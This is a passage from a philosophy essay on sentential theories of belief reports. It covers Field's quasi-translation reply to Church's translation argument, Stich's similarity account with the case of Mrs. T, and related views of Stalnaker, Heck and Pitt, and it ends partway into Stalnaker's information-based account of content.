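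Harman proposed in 1999 that statements such as "'Bruder' means brother" are short for statements such as "'Bruder' means the same as 'brother'". This is nearly right, but it fails when people talk about how things might have been. Suppose English speakers had used "brother" for sisters and "sister" for brothers, and German speakers had also swapped "Bruder" and "Schwester". "Bruder" and "brother" would still have meant the same as each other, but "Bruder" would have meant sister, not brother.

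Field's version is that "Bruder" means what "brother" *actually* means. "Actually" ties the comparison to how English speakers in fact use the word, even when we are discussing a situation in which they use it differently. In the situation with the swapped words, "Bruder" doesn't mean what "brother" actually means, so Field's analysis gives the right result. It also gives the right result if only the English words change, since "Bruder" would still have meant brother even though "brother" would no longer have been a good translation of it.

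Field calls a word in the position of "brother" a "linguistic exemplar", because the speaker offers it as an example of something with the right meaning. Whole sentences can also be exemplars. Field takes the word "that" in "'Hunde bellen' means that dogs bark" to signal that "dogs bark" is one. The that-clause of a belief report works the same way. "Lena believes that the Danube is longer than the Rhine" is true if Lena believes* a sentence that means what the reporter's sentence "The Danube is longer than the Rhine" actually means.

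The word "actually" is necessary here as well. If English speakers had used "longer" to mean shorter, Lena would still have looked at the same atlas and formed the same belief about the two rivers. Without "actually", the analysis would imply that Lena, a German schoolgirl, could have lacked that belief just because English was different.

This partly answers the complaint that Field turns reports about other people into reports about our own words. The report uses the reporter's sentence, but whether it is true depends on Lena, who need not have heard of English. Leeds (1979), in *Church's Translation Argument*, makes the same point about a simpler account, on which to say that John believes that the moon is round is to relate John to the English sentence "the moon is round". Leeds notes that John can stand in that relation without speaking English, or any language. He compares belief reports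 with statements of temperature, since the air can be at 50 degrees Fahrenheit even though people invented the scale.

*A Sentential Theory for Propositional Attitudes* contains an analysis with almost the same structure as Field's. Pierre believes that London is pretty if he believes some sentence that translates as "London is pretty". He need not have any attitude to an English sentence, and even if he speaks English, he may believe a different sentence with the same meaning. Unlike Field's analysis, this one requires the sentences that people believe to belong to public languages.

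### Church's translation argument

The logician Alonzo Church published an argument in 1950 that many philosophers have thought fatal to accounts of this kind. His target was Rudolf Carnap, but the argument applies to any view on which a belief report refers to a sentence. Felappi (2014), in *In Defence of Sententialism*, sets it out with the report "Pierre believes that snow is white". It goes roughly like this:

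1. On a sentential account, the report means the same as an analysis that relates Pierre to an English sentence: "Pierre believes 'Snow is white'". (This is not good English, but it avoids taking a view on what the relation is.)
2. The Italian translation of the report is "Pierre crede che la neve è bianca".
3. The Italian translation of the analysis is "Pierre crede 'Snow is white'". The English words stay as they are, because the analysis is about those words.
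4. If the report and the analysis mean the same, then so do their translations.
5. But the translations don't mean the same. From the translated report, someone who speaks only Italian learns what Pierre believes. From the translated analysis, she learns only that he has some relation to a string of foreign words.
6. So the report and the analysis don't mean the same, and the sentential account is false.

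Church didn't think translating into another language was essential to the argument. English speakers understand "Snow is white" as soon as they see it, so they easily overlook the difference between being told about the sentence and being told what it means. Translation makes the difference easier to see because the quoted words stay in a language the hearer doesn't know.

Some of Carnap's defenders replied that he was not trying to give the meaning of belief reports, only something logically equivalent to them. Field could have said something similar in 1978, when he was explaining what belief consists in rather than defining the word. He can't easily say this about his later account, because in 2001 he wrote that to say a word means brother "is just to say" that its meaning-characteristics are equivalent to those of his own word. This is a claim about what speakers are saying, and Church's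 argument applies to claims of that kind.

### Field's reply: quasi-translation

Field rejects the Italian translation of the analysis. For the statement about "Bruder", the disputed translation is "'Bruder' (in tedesco) significa lo stesso di 'brother' (in inglese)", which keeps the English word. Field thinks the right one is "'Bruder' (in tedesco) significa lo stesso di 'fratello' (in italiano)". An Italian who hears this learns what "Bruder" means, just as she would from the ordinary Italian statement that "Bruder" means *fratello*. Field calls this quasi-translation, in which the translator also replaces the quoted word with its counterpart in the new language. Quasi-translating the report about Pierre gives "Pierre crede 'La neve è bianca'", and the difference Church relied on disappears.

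To show that this is a reasonable way to convey what somebody said, Field imagines a witness before the Warren Commission, which investigated the assassination of President Kennedy. The witness points to a place on his own head to show "where the bullet hit". Years later, someone giving a literal account of his testimony points to her own head. Pointing to the witness's head would preserve what he pointed at, but his testimony was not about his own head.

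Several philosophers, including Peter Geach, Michael Dummett and Tyler Burge, had defended other sentential accounts against Church in this way. They observed that translators often translate quoted words when that is the only way to get the point across, as with the dialogue in a foreign novel.

Raimondi accepts that such translations are often useful, but denies that they answer Church's argument. Literal translation is still possible, and Raimondi holds that we should use it to find out what a sentence means. A literal translation must at least preserve the rule that determines what each expression refers to in a given context. The quotation "'brother'" refers to an English word and "'fratello'" refers to an Italian one, so a translation that replaces one with the other is not literal. A literal translation keeps "brother", and Church's argument still works. Raimondi allows that English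 speakers can easily infer what "Bruder" means from the claim that it means the same as "brother", but only because they also know what "brother" means.

The comparison with temperature helps show what they disagree about. When an American forecaster says that it will be 50 degrees, an Italian broadcaster passing this on should say 10, and nobody would think he had changed the forecast. If the American had said "50 degrees Fahrenheit", the broadcaster could also have translated this literally and told his viewers something true that most of them couldn't use. So it matters whether the scale is part of what the speaker says.

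Raimondi thinks the analysis has to include "in English", because a word can mean different things in different languages. Field's quasi-translation then has to change "English" to "italiano" as well, although "English" is not in quotation marks. Leeds doubts that belief reports contain hidden words of this kind, because he can't see what rule of grammar would delete "English" from the underlying sentence and leave "German" alone. Field's wording in 2001, "my term", suggests that the scale is the speaker's own language. This explains why a change of speaker calls for a change of exemplar. But it doesn't produce a literal translation, because "brother" is not a word in the Italian speaker's language, and she would be wrong to say that "Bruder" means what "brother" means in hers. Field still needs a special rule that the quoted word changes too.

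Raimondi objects that Field has no reason to adopt this rule except that it saves his theory. But the witness example gives him another reason, since people do treat examples in this way when they report what somebody has said. Raimondi also objects that quasi-translation is too loose. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus, and "Espero" is the Italian for "Hesperus". If Field may choose his translations, Raimondi argues, he could count "Espero brilla nel cielo" as a quasi-translation of "Phosphorus shines in the sky". Then anyone who accepts the Italian sentence would believe that Phosphorus shines in the sky, even if they don't know that the two names refer to the same planet. But a translation of words inside quotation marks still has to be a good one, and "Espero" is a bad translation of "Phosphorus". People who don't know that Hesperus is Phosphorus make different inferences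 with the two names, and inferences are among the things that Field compares.

### Does a different spelling make a different belief?

Raimondi also has two arguments that don't depend on foreign languages. English allows two spellings of the same word, "archaeology" and "archeology", so if the German word "Archäologie" means archaeology, it also means archeology. But swapping synonyms inside quotation marks can turn a truth into a falsehood. For example, "lawyer" has six letters, but "attorney" doesn't. Raimondi concludes that the inference from "archaeology" to "archeology" is invalid on the quotational analysis.

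This seems to be a mistake. According to the analysis, "Archäologie" means the same as "archaeology", and we have assumed that "archaeology" means the same as "archeology". Two words that mean the same as a third mean the same as each other, so "Archäologie" means the same as "archeology". This inference doesn't require replacing anything inside quotation marks.

The argument about what people learn is harder to answer. Suppose Tim has only seen the spelling "archaeology" and Sam has only seen "archeology". Each looks up "Archäologie" in a German dictionary, translates the definition with a bilingual dictionary, and understands the result the same way. They seem to have learned the same thing about German. But if they learned that "Archäologie" has the same meaning as a certain English word, Tim learned something about one spelling and Sam learned something about another.

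Field can say that "Archäologie means archaeology", as Tim would write it, is a quasi-translation of what Sam would write. Tim and Sam then count as having the same belief, just as an English speaker and an Italian speaker can. This is a sensible answer, but it relies on quasi-translation within a single language, where there was supposed to be nothing to translate. It also confirms that the quotation marks in Field's analysis, as he admits, "don't behave quite like ordinary quotation marks". Raimondi replies that the puzzle was how "brother" works in these statements, and that calling it an unusual sort of quotation only restates the puzzle. That is too harsh, since Field does say that the word provides the standard with which the speaker compares "Bruder". But he doesn't define quasi-translation, so he hasn't fully explained how the comparison works.

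### Can ordinary quotation do the job?

Felappi defends a simpler view, on which that-clauses refer to sentences and quotation works as it always does. She starts from the fact that people can't help understanding a sentence in a language they know, even when someone only quotes it. This is why polite people avoid quoting rude words, although the name of a rude word is not itself rude. Ordinary quotation shows the reader the word itself. If we instead named words by a code that replaced letters with numbers, the name for "Mary" would be 13\*1\*18\*25, and a reader would have to do some work to recover the word.

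She then imagines two English speakers who hear someone say, "Pierre said, 'La neve è bianca'." Only one of them knows Italian, so only one finds out what Pierre said about snow. Yet both understood what they heard as a sentence of English, so the difference must be due to what they know about the words Pierre used, not to what the sentence refers to.

Felappi thinks Church overlooked a choice that translators face whenever quotation is involved. Church argues that a belief report and its analysis differ in what they refer to, because their translations tell an Italian different things. But a translator must either keep the reference to the English sentence, which Italian readers won't understand, or refer to an Italian sentence instead. A sentential account therefore predicts the difference that Church used against it.

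The philosopher Nathan Salmon had criticized replies of this sort, saying that the argument concerns what a sentence means, not what a hearer can work out from it. Felappi answers that Church himself relied on what the sentences would convey to an Italian. She seems to be right about this. What the Italian learns doesn't prove that the report and the analysis have different meanings.

One problem with Felappi's view is that it implies that an English and an Italian reporter who describe Pierre's belief refer to different sentences, so neither report is a strictly literal translation of the other. Ordinarily we would say that the two reporters have said exactly the same thing about Pierre. Field's account is meant to preserve this judgment, but Felappi can say only that they have conveyed the same thing.

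### Knowing the report without knowing the belief

The American philosopher Stephen Schiffer raised a related objection that is harder to answer by distinguishing what a sentence means from what it conveys, because it concerns which reports are true. Someone tells Zoltan, who speaks only Hungarian, that Pierre believes the English sentence "Snow is white". Zoltan doesn't know what the sentence means. If "Pierre believes that snow is white" means only that Pierre believes that English sentence, then Zoltan knows that Pierre believes that snow is white. But surely he doesn't know this, since he can't tell whether Pierre's belief is about snow or something else.

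G. E. Moore had made a similar point about meaning in lectures in the 1930s. A person could truthfully say that "Bruder" means the same as "brother" without knowing what "brother" means, and she would not have told anybody what "Bruder" means by saying so.

Field answers by applying his account of belief reports to the report about Zoltan. He considers two friends who speak only Italian. One believes that "Bruder" means what "fratello" means in Italian. The other, Marco, believes that "Bruder" means the same as the English word "brother", which he doesn't understand. The objection is that Field's analysis seems to credit Marco, rather than his friend, with the belief that "Bruder" means brother. Field replies that to have this belief, a person must accept a quasi-translation of "'Bruder' means brother" in a language he understands. In Italian, this will be a sentence about "fratello". Marco's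 friend accepts such a sentence and Marco doesn't, so the analysis correctly credits the friend with the belief.

We can treat Zoltan's case in the same way. To know that Pierre believes that snow is white, Zoltan has to accept some Hungarian counterpart of the report, with a Hungarian sentence about snow in its that-clause. Being told about an English sentence doesn't give him such a counterpart. This answers Schiffer's objection without any new assumptions, provided we allow quasi-translation. Otherwise, Field has no answer to Schiffer or to Church.

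Felappi doesn't avoid the problem this way. She thinks that anyone who takes that-clauses to refer to sentences should concede that Zoltan knows that Pierre believes that snow is white. She tries to make this easier to accept by arguing that the problem can't arise in ordinary life, because a that-clause has to be in the same language as the rest of the report. "Pierre believes that la neve è bianca" is ungrammatical, she says. So people who understand a report will normally understand the sentence in its that-clause and know what the believer believes.

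This shows that cases like Zoltan's are unusual, but an unusual case can still be a counterexample. So Felappi also argues that those who take propositions to be the objects of belief are no better off. Suppose Mary, who knows nothing about particle physics, hears Professor Higgs say that the Standard Model rests on the existence of Higgs's boson, and takes him to be sincere. It seems true that Mary thinks that Higgs believes this. If hearing the words is enough for her to grasp the proposition he believes, then hearing "Snow is white" should be enough for Zoltan. Otherwise, a defender of propositions has to explain how the report about Mary can be true.

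One explanation is that the report is about Higgs's words, meaning that Mary thinks he believes a certain sentence. But suppose she studies physics and years later is an expert on bosons. At some point a belief about a proposition must have replaced her belief about a sentence, and there seems to be no principled way to say when. On Felappi's simpler description, Mary had one belief all along and gradually came to understand the sentence better.

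The case of Mary shows that understanding comes in degrees, and that belief reports can be true when people understand very little. It doesn't show that Zoltan is in the same position as Mary. She knows that "rests on" and "existence" have their usual meanings and that Higgs was talking about physics, and she can use his words to ask him what he meant. Zoltan has only a string of sounds. A defender of propositions could reasonably say that a partial grasp is enough for a belief report, and that Mary has one and Zoltan doesn't. There is no sharp line between cases like theirs, but the line between understanding a sentence and not understanding it isn't sharp either.

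The American philosopher Kirk Ludwig argued more directly in 2014 that accounts based on propositions face the same problem. Suppose that the that-clause in "Pierre believes that snow is white" refers to a proposition, the same one that the phrase "the proposition expressed by 'Snow is white'" refers to. Zoltan can know that Pierre believes the proposition expressed by "Snow is white", because someone can tell him so in Hungarian, quoting the English words. If it doesn't matter how we refer to the proposition, then Zoltan knows that Pierre believes that snow is white, even though he has no idea what Pierre thinks about snow.

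Felappi notes that one can avoid the problem by following the German logician Gottlob Frege and holding that two expressions may refer to the same thing in different ways, and that the difference affects what somebody knows. The that-clause would then contribute something that the description of the proposition doesn't. Felappi reports that Ludwig admits he has no conclusive argument against this version.

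Ludwig's argument therefore counts against the view that a that-clause need only refer to the right proposition. It does not count against Frege's view, but if Frege is right, Schiffer's objection gives much less reason to prefer propositions to sentences. If a that-clause can pick out a proposition in a special way, so that people who understand the clause know what the belief is, it could pick out a sentence in a special way too. On Field's account it does something like this, since the reporter uses a sentence her hearers understand to give an example of what the believer has in mind.

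## How close must the translation be?

Field's formula requires Lena's German sentence about the rivers to translate as the reporter's English one. The report about Lena is plainly true, and nobody would withdraw it on learning that she and the reporter think of the Danube differently. Lena thinks of it as the river that rises in the Black Forest and flows through Ulm. The reporter has never heard of Ulm and thinks of the Danube as the river in the waltz. Each would therefore draw conclusions from her own sentence that the other wouldn't. If translation had to preserve meaning exactly, these differences would probably make the report false.

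The same problem arises between people who share a language, since no two people reason with "Danube", "inflation" or "bank" in exactly the same way. If every such difference counted as a difference in meaning, people could report only their own beliefs.

A stricter standard would ignore what people know and compare only how sentences are put together. Carnap proposed something like this, which he called "intensional isomorphism". Two sentences are intensionally isomorphic when they are built in the same way from parts that match in meaning. But good translations often break this rule. A German who is hungry says "Ich habe Hunger", literally "I have hunger", and no English speaker would think "She believes that she is hungry" misreports her. *A sentential theory* (1992) replaces Carnap's requirement with the weaker relation of translation.

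The natural repair is to require only approximate synonymy, a similarity of meaning close enough for the purpose of the report. Field's practical standards of translation already suggest this. He later speaks of "equivalent" meaning-characteristics, which sounds stricter, but these include the inferences people make, and he can hardly have meant that the inferences must all be the same. This leaves open how similar the meanings must be, and in which respects.

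### Mrs. T and President McKinley

In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich describes a woman he calls Mrs. T, who worked for his family when he was a child. The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 had shocked her as a young woman, and in her sixties she still liked to recount it and explain its effects on the politics of the day. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. She forgot who had won a recent election, then how the Senate differed from the House, and eventually what a president did and who George Washington was.

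Some weeks before she died, somebody asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she answered that he had been assassinated. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead. She didn't know what an assassination was or whether assassinated people die, and she no longer remembered what dying was. When the questioner asked about McKinley again, she gave the same answer.

Nearly everyone Stich asked said that she did not believe it. Stich idealizes the case by supposing that she had lost only memories and could reason as well as ever. On that supposition, if somebody had restored the sentences she had lost, her inner sentence about McKinley would have combined with them just as it used to. So a theory that sorts inner sentences by what they would do in combination with others implies that her belief never changed.

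Field can locate the change in the half of his formula that concerns translation. Mrs. T still believed* a sentence, since she had it stored and it guided her answers. If the report that she believed McKinley was assassinated is false, that is because her sentence no longer translated as ours. Whether it did depends on which inferences a translator compares. Most people go straight from "McKinley was assassinated" to "McKinley is dead". Mrs. T didn't, though she would have if she had still had the sentence "Assassinated people are dead". So her sentence doesn't translate as ours if translators compare the inferences people actually make, but it does if they compare the inferences people would make with the same background beliefs. The common verdict, that she didn't believe McKinley was assassinated, supports comparing actual inferences. But those depend on everything else a person believes,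 so by that standard two people's sentences could almost never be exactly synonymous.

It's also hard to say when she stopped believing it. Stich, in *A Content Theory of Belief*, thinks there was no such moment, and that her belief became less and less the belief that McKinley was assassinated. He says the same about his son, who at eight could assert that E = mc². The more physics the boy learns, the more apt it is to say that he believes it, but no particular lesson makes that true.

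### Reports as judgments of similarity

Stich concludes from cases like these that someone reporting a belief claims similarity, not sameness. On his account, a person who says "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury" is saying that Andrea has a certain belief and then performing a little skit, with the words after "that" as the script. The reporter is claiming that Andrea's state is similar to the one that would be behind those words if the reporter were saying them in the ordinary, sincere way. That second state has to be hypothetical because we can understand a report that somebody believes Buckingham Palace is filled with pickles, even though probably nobody has ever sincerely asserted it.

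Stich takes the idea of the skit from Davidson, who thought that "that" in such reports points to the words that follow it. This helps with ambiguity, which is also a difficulty for Field's formula. Suppose Charlie is pacing in front of a building, and a friend explains, "He believes his girlfriend has gone to the bank." The sentence "His girlfriend has gone to the bank" could be about a riverbank, and about any number of women. If the report compared Charlie's belief with the sentence in general, it would be just as ambiguous, but it isn't. Stich compares the report with "The scout examined the tracks and pointed like that", where we learn which way the scout pointed by watching the speaker point. Field can say much the same by taking "my sentence" to mean the sentence as the reporter uses it on that occasion.

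Unlike Field, Stich doesn't require an inner sentence. He thinks common sense takes beliefs to be complex inner states whose parts can recur in other beliefs, and he sees nothing in common sense that makes these states sentences. He allows that the disagreement may be slight, because defenders of inner sentences often leave the idea as little more than a metaphor.

States can be similar in many respects, and Stich thinks three matter most. The most basic is what he calls causal-pattern similarity, which states have when their potential causes and effects are similar. Beliefs are ideologically similar when the beliefs around them are alike. Boris and Marie both say "Abstract art is bourgeois", but if they disagree about what makes anything bourgeois, we may hesitate to say that they believe the same thing. Beliefs are similar in reference when the words people would use to express them refer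 to the same things.

Which respect matters most depends on the conversation, and Stich shows this by putting Mrs. T in an imaginary experiment. She sees her husband strapped to a chair, apparently receiving electric shocks. The experimenters tell her that the red button will stop the shocks if McKinley was assassinated, and the green one will if he wasn't. She rushes to press the red button. It now seems almost impossible to avoid saying that she pressed it because she believed that McKinley was assassinated. Her memory is no better than before, but the story draws attention to an inference she can still make and away from the beliefs she has lost.

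Sometimes no single sentence of the reporter's matches the believer's in every way that counts, because one matches it in reference and another in causal pattern. When a man attacked by a bear thinks "I am being attacked by a bear", we report that he believes that he is being attacked by a bear, and "he" refers to the right man. But the belief a bystander would express with "He is being attacked by a bear" makes the bystander run for help, while the victim rolls up like a ball. To find a belief with similar effects, the bystander has to imagine saying "I". Stich suggests that, by convention, words like "he" in these reports match the believer's thought in reference, while the corresponding "I" sentence matches it in causal pattern.

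Some psychological research makes this account more plausible. People are quicker to judge that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is, and they rate robins as more typical birds. This suggests that they classify things partly by how closely they resemble typical cases, rather than by checking a definition. Stich admits that none of this research bears directly on belief reports.

### Passing a report along

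Similarity of meaning, unlike sameness, isn't transitive. One person's word can be similar in meaning to a second person's, and the second's to a third's, without the first's being similar to the third's. Suppose a concept consists of ten inferences a person is ready to make, and two people's words are close enough in meaning if the people share at least eight. Asha, Bruno and Clara all say "Inflation is harmful". If we number the possible inferences with "inflation", Asha makes 1 to 10, Bruno 3 to 12 and Clara 5 to 14. Asha and Bruno share eight (3 to 10), and so do Bruno and Clara (5 to 12). But Asha and Clara share only six (5 to 10), so their words are not close enough.

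Bruno can therefore truly tell Asha that Clara believes inflation is harmful. Asha's word is close enough to Bruno's for her to understand him in her own terms, so she repeats what he said, but the same report is false when she makes it.

This weakens some of what Field's account seemed to deliver. One of Raimondi's objections to Field fails because two words that mean the same as a third mean the same as each other, but that principle isn't generally true of approximate synonymy. It does hold for "archaeology" and "archeology" when used by someone who treats them as spellings of one word, because she makes the same inferences with both. But an Italian who repeats an English speaker's report about Pierre may be in Asha's position. Quasi-translation was supposed to let the Italian and the English speaker say exactly the same thing about Pierre, and now they may say only roughly the same thing.

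The problem arises only when the reporter changes, because Field's formula compares every believer with the words of one reporter. Suppose Asha says that Bruno believes everything Clara believes, and that Clara believes that prices are rising. It follows that Bruno believes that prices are rising, since Asha compares both of them with her own sentence.

It also matches experience. Nobody would rely on a fourth-hand account of what a theologian believes about grace, even if everyone in the chain was honest and careful. But hearsay becomes less reliable gradually, with each retelling, and the cutoff at eight inferences is artificial. Without the cutoff, Asha's report about Clara is just worse than Bruno's.

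### One child, two verdicts

Stich imagines two quiz show producers who want a child called Alice to win a small sum but not the grand prize. One suggests asking her what E equals in Einstein's equation. The other, who has interviewed her, objects that she knows that E = mc². This sounds natural. But if the producers needed somebody to use the equation to solve a problem, it would be just as natural to say that Alice doesn't really believe it, because she has no idea what it means, even though nothing about her has changed.

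Judgments of similarity often vary with context in this way. Stich observes that the Soviet Union is more like Canada than like Cuba when people are discussing climate, but more like Cuba when they are discussing politics. On his account, the two verdicts on Alice don't contradict each other, because the speakers are comparing her with themselves in different respects.

One might object that reports of belief can be so exact that changing a single word makes a true report false. Stich replies that claims of similarity can be exact too. A gallery visitor can call a Velázquez portrait very similar to a Rembrandt even if only one of the sitters wears earrings. But if a laboratory expert says that a forgery is very similar to the original, the forger can't have left out the earrings. Reports of belief become equally exact when we care about the believer's words. Tom has heard of a politician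 called Ike but has never come across the name "Eisenhower". Normally we could say that Tom believes that Eisenhower was a politician, but we would hesitate to say so if we were explaining why he failed to give Eisenhower's name in an exam.

To allow for this, Field's formula must say that X believes* some sentence that translates *closely enough for present purposes* as my sentence "p". Alice can then satisfy the formula in one conversation and not in another, just as a café two miles away is nearby for a driver but not for somebody on foot, although the distance is the same. The materialist can treat belief in the same way, provided he can describe Alice's state without mentioning anybody's purposes.

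Sometimes, though, we want a single answer. Jurors may have to decide whether a man believed that the paper he signed was a will. If they use different standards of similarity, they may disagree even if none of them is wrong about what is in the man's head. The purpose of the trial may settle which standard to use, but it may not.

### Twenty-six times one hundred

Requiring a translation to preserve reference wouldn't be enough to fix the standard. Stalnaker imagines a community of English speakers who do arithmetic in base eight. They lack the words "eight" and "nine", and use "ten" and "eleven" to refer to the numbers eight and nine. A child in this community has a belief he would express by saying, "Twenty-six times one hundred equals twenty-six hundred."

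In base eight, "twenty-six" stands for two eights and six, which is 22. "One hundred" stands for eight eights, which is 64, and "twenty-six hundred" stands for 1,408. So if we translate in a way that keeps the reference of every number word, we report that the child believes that twenty-two times sixty-four equals fourteen hundred eight. That equation is true, but Stalnaker thinks the report doesn't accurately capture the child's state of mind, and it clearly doesn't. The child only had to notice that multiplying by "one hundred" puts two zeros on the end, while the report makes him sound as if he had done a long multiplication.

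Keeping the child's words unchanged would be no better, because in ordinary English they refer to 26 and 100, and he wasn't talking about those numbers. A better translation is "two eights and six, times eight eights, equals two eights and six lots of eight eights". This has the right reference and is as obvious to us as the child's sentence is to him, though nobody would normally say it.

The best report depends on why we want one. If the child is about to pay for sixty-four eggs at twenty-two cents each, the numbers matter most, and the report with "fourteen hundred eight" gives the shopkeeper the information he needs. A teacher who wants to know whether the child understands place value needs the report that follows the child's notation.

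Stalnaker instead suggests that mathematical beliefs like the child's may be partly about notations and structures, not simply about numbers independently of how people represent them. The ancient Greeks believed that the square root of two is irrational, and so do we, even though we share no words or numerals with them. He thinks we may be able to say this because their notation and ours have similar structures. If so, a translator of mathematics has to preserve some of the structure as well as the reference.

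Field's meaning-characteristics already cover both inferences and links to the world, but in the child's case, matching the inferences leads to one translation and matching the links leads to another. A list of things to compare doesn't settle which to give up when the translator can't keep them all.

### Are the beliefs loose, or only the reports?

Field can say that a belief is definite even when our description of it is vague, just as the temperature is definite when a forecaster says it will be about ten degrees. Clara has a particular inner sentence and makes particular inferences with it, whoever is describing her. Asha and Bruno disagree about whether their own sentence matches it closely enough.

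Heck's *Solving Frege's Puzzle* (2012) gives this reply some independent support. Like Stalnaker, Heck distinguishes what belief is from what belief reports mean, and sees no general reason to think that a report is true only if its that-clause has exactly the same content as one of the person's beliefs.

Heck also uses an example to show why the states themselves need finer distinctions than a loose report may record. Fred reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died. He admires Twain's books, but the news doesn't affect him personally. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens has died. Fred was very fond of Sam, an eccentric neighbor, and is upset. He doesn't know that Sam was Mark Twain. If we attributed beliefs by reference alone, we could have said from the start that Fred believed Sam Clemens had died, but then we couldn't explain why his mood changed when it did. Heck concludes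 that Fred acquired a new belief from the grocer, while allowing that it might have the same content as the old one. In Field's terms, Fred came to believe* a second sentence.

So reports of belief can be loose even if there are definite facts about believers. Some philosophers can't use this reply, because they think the facts about what people believe just reflect our practice of attributing beliefs to them, and so a loose practice would make belief loose too. Heck gives Davidson and Daniel Dennett as examples.

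The reply also changes what Field's formula explains. In 1978 he wanted to show a materialist how a person could be related to the proposition that the bridge is closed. If "believes that the bridge is closed" covers many states that resemble one another to varying degrees, there may be no single such relation to explain. The materialist still has to explain believing* and the features that translators compare, but he no longer has to find one physical fact common to all and only the people who believe that the bridge is closed. This seems a reasonable answer to Brentano's problem, but it depends on giving up the assumption that each true report picks out one exact relation.

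On a stricter view, loose reports are useful without being true. Pitt, in *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, points out that we often need to know only what people are thinking about, what they take it to be like and what they are likely to do. We can learn this from an inexact report, so it can count as true for practical purposes even when it is literally false.

Pitt gives an example to show why we shouldn't call such reports literally true. A man thinks that some of the animals people call "cats" are giant salamanders, and that his neighbor keeps one. He sees the neighbor's pet near the bird bath and mutters that the cat is stalking crickets. His aunt overhears him and reports that he believes that a cat is stalking crickets. Pitt argues that if a cat is by definition a mammal and her report is literally true, then the man believes that there is a mammal in the yard. But the man has an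 amphibian in mind, so one belief would have two contradictory contents.

The argument targets the American philosopher Brian Loar, who accepted that beliefs have two kinds of content, one social and one personal. It has less force against Field or Stich. Saying that the man's state is similar to one the aunt would express with her word "cat" doesn't imply that he would agree with everything she infers from it. Stich goes further. He says that when we ascribe content to a belief, we are only describing the belief in a certain way, and he denies that ordinary talk about belief involves things called contents.

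Field could still borrow Pitt's idea, require exact synonymy for literal truth, and treat other reports as useful approximations. Then reports would no longer change in truth value when they pass from Bruno to Asha. But the report about Lena and the Danube would be literally false, and so would most of what people say about one another's beliefs. It's better to accept that some true reports are less exact than others.

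### Believers with very different theories

When the English chemist Joseph Priestley produced oxygen in 1774, he called it "dephlogisticated air". He thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't in fact exist, and that this air could take up more of it than ordinary air because it had so little to begin with. Did Priestley believe that oxygen helps things burn? The gas in his jar was oxygen, and he saw a candle burn brightly in it. But he would have explained this by the absence of phlogiston, and no word of ours leads to the same inferences as his. Translating his term as "oxygen" leaves out his theory, and the alternative, "air without phlogiston", doesn't identify the gas.

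In *Egocentric Content*, Field holds that what we should say about the beliefs of communities with radically different theories is indeterminate, and that this is unsurprising on his approach. If we describe people's beliefs by comparing their sentences with ours, some sentences of people with very different theories may have no good match. Several poor matches may be equally close, and none of them has to be the correct one.

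Stich imagines future scientists who have a radically new theory of hydrogen and who say, as we do, that the Hindenburg exploded because it was filled with hydrogen. When he asks whether they believe the same thing as we do, most people who haven't already adopted a philosophical theory feel that the answer is yes and no.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that translation must have a single right answer. Philosophers who believe in a richer relation of reference would need to say which thing "dephlogisticated air" referred to, and it isn't obvious that they could. But the reply supports Field only modestly, because Stich's account predicts the same hesitation, as would any other account based on similarity.

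It also doesn't deal with every kind of looseness. The child who counts in base eight agrees with us about all of arithmetic, yet his sentence still has two imperfect translations. Alice belongs to our own community, and each conversation about her seems to have a clear answer. The answer changes with the purpose of the conversation, and a lack of good matches wouldn't explain that.

### Psychology without that-clauses

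If reports of belief are this loose, a science that relied on them might be in trouble. In *Computational psychology and interpretation theory*, an essay already circulating in 1979, Putnam (2010) describes disagreeing with the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who told him that cognitive psychology is impossible without a well-defined notion of sameness of content.

Field's division of belief into two halves gives one reason to side with Putnam, because it lets psychologists study believing* without deciding how to translate anybody's sentences. In Stich's experiment, Mrs. T has stored "McKinley was assassinated", and the experimenters add "If McKinley was assassinated, the red button will stop the shocks." She infers "The red button will stop the shocks", wants the shocks to stop, and presses the button. The explanation uses the general rule that someone who believes* a conditional and its first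 part will tend to believe* its second part. The rule applies to Mrs. T whether or not she still knows what an assassination is. It also applies to Lena, who reasons in German, and to the child who counts in base eight.

The rule concerns how sentences are related within one person's head, so it doesn't require anyone to match sentences between people. Other psychological claims do require this, such as the claim that people who believe that the bridge is closed usually take the ferry. Anna and Lena may both believe this about the bridge, though their inner sentences have different shapes. A researcher could group the sentences by their causes and effects, but no two people's sentences will have exactly the same ones, so she would again have to judge similarity. She could also group them by what they are about, but then she would have to translate them.

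The computer scientist John McCarthy didn't think this should worry anyone. In his *Comments on Putnam's "Computational Psychology and Interpretation Theory"* (1979), he agreed with Putnam and went further. He favored giving up notions of sameness for almost all concepts, or at least making them secondary, partly because this would make approximate and partial theories more feasible. He said an interpretation can be approximate in two ways. It can cover only a limited subject, or it can cover more but sometimes be wrong. We could interpret Mrs. T in the first way by considering only which button she will press. If we say without qualification that she believes McKinley was assassinated, we are interpreting her in the second way, and we will be wrong when someone asks her whether he is dead.

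For the researcher at the ferry, an approximate match is probably enough. Anna and Lena may have very different ideas about why bridges close and who closes them. But if each stored a sentence when she saw the barrier, and that sentence keeps her from trying to drive across, the researcher can count both as believing that the bridge is closed. If the researcher were studying what people know about engineering, she would need a stricter standard and might have to put Anna and Lena in different groups.

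## Could a believer store information in something other than sentences?

The researcher at the ferry could group Anna with Lena because each had stored a sentence when she saw the barrier. If Lena had stored no sentence and had only changed her mental map of the town so that no road crossed the river there, she would still take the ferry, and most people would still say she believes that the bridge is closed. Under Field's formula, she believes this only if something in the map counts as a sentence.

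In *Inquiry*, Stalnaker (1984) defended the main alternative, a "pragmatic" approach to mental representation that starts from the role beliefs play in guiding action. He contrasted it with a "linguistic" approach, which explains thought on the model of speech. On the pragmatic approach, what Lena believes doesn't depend on the format in which she stores the information about the closure.

### Information and normal conditions

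When the needle of a car's working fuel gauge points to half, it does so because the tank is half full, and it would point elsewhere if the tank were fuller or emptier. In Stalnaker's terms, the needle's position carries the information that the tank is half full. But the needle may also point to half when the tank is nearly empty, because a wire has come loose or because the car is on a steep hill and the fuel has run to one end of the tank. Because of such cases, Stalnaker defines content by the information that a state would carry under normal conditions.

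Normal conditions cover both the surroundings (level ground) and the mechanism (sound wiring). The needle on the hill therefore still has the false content that the tank is half full.

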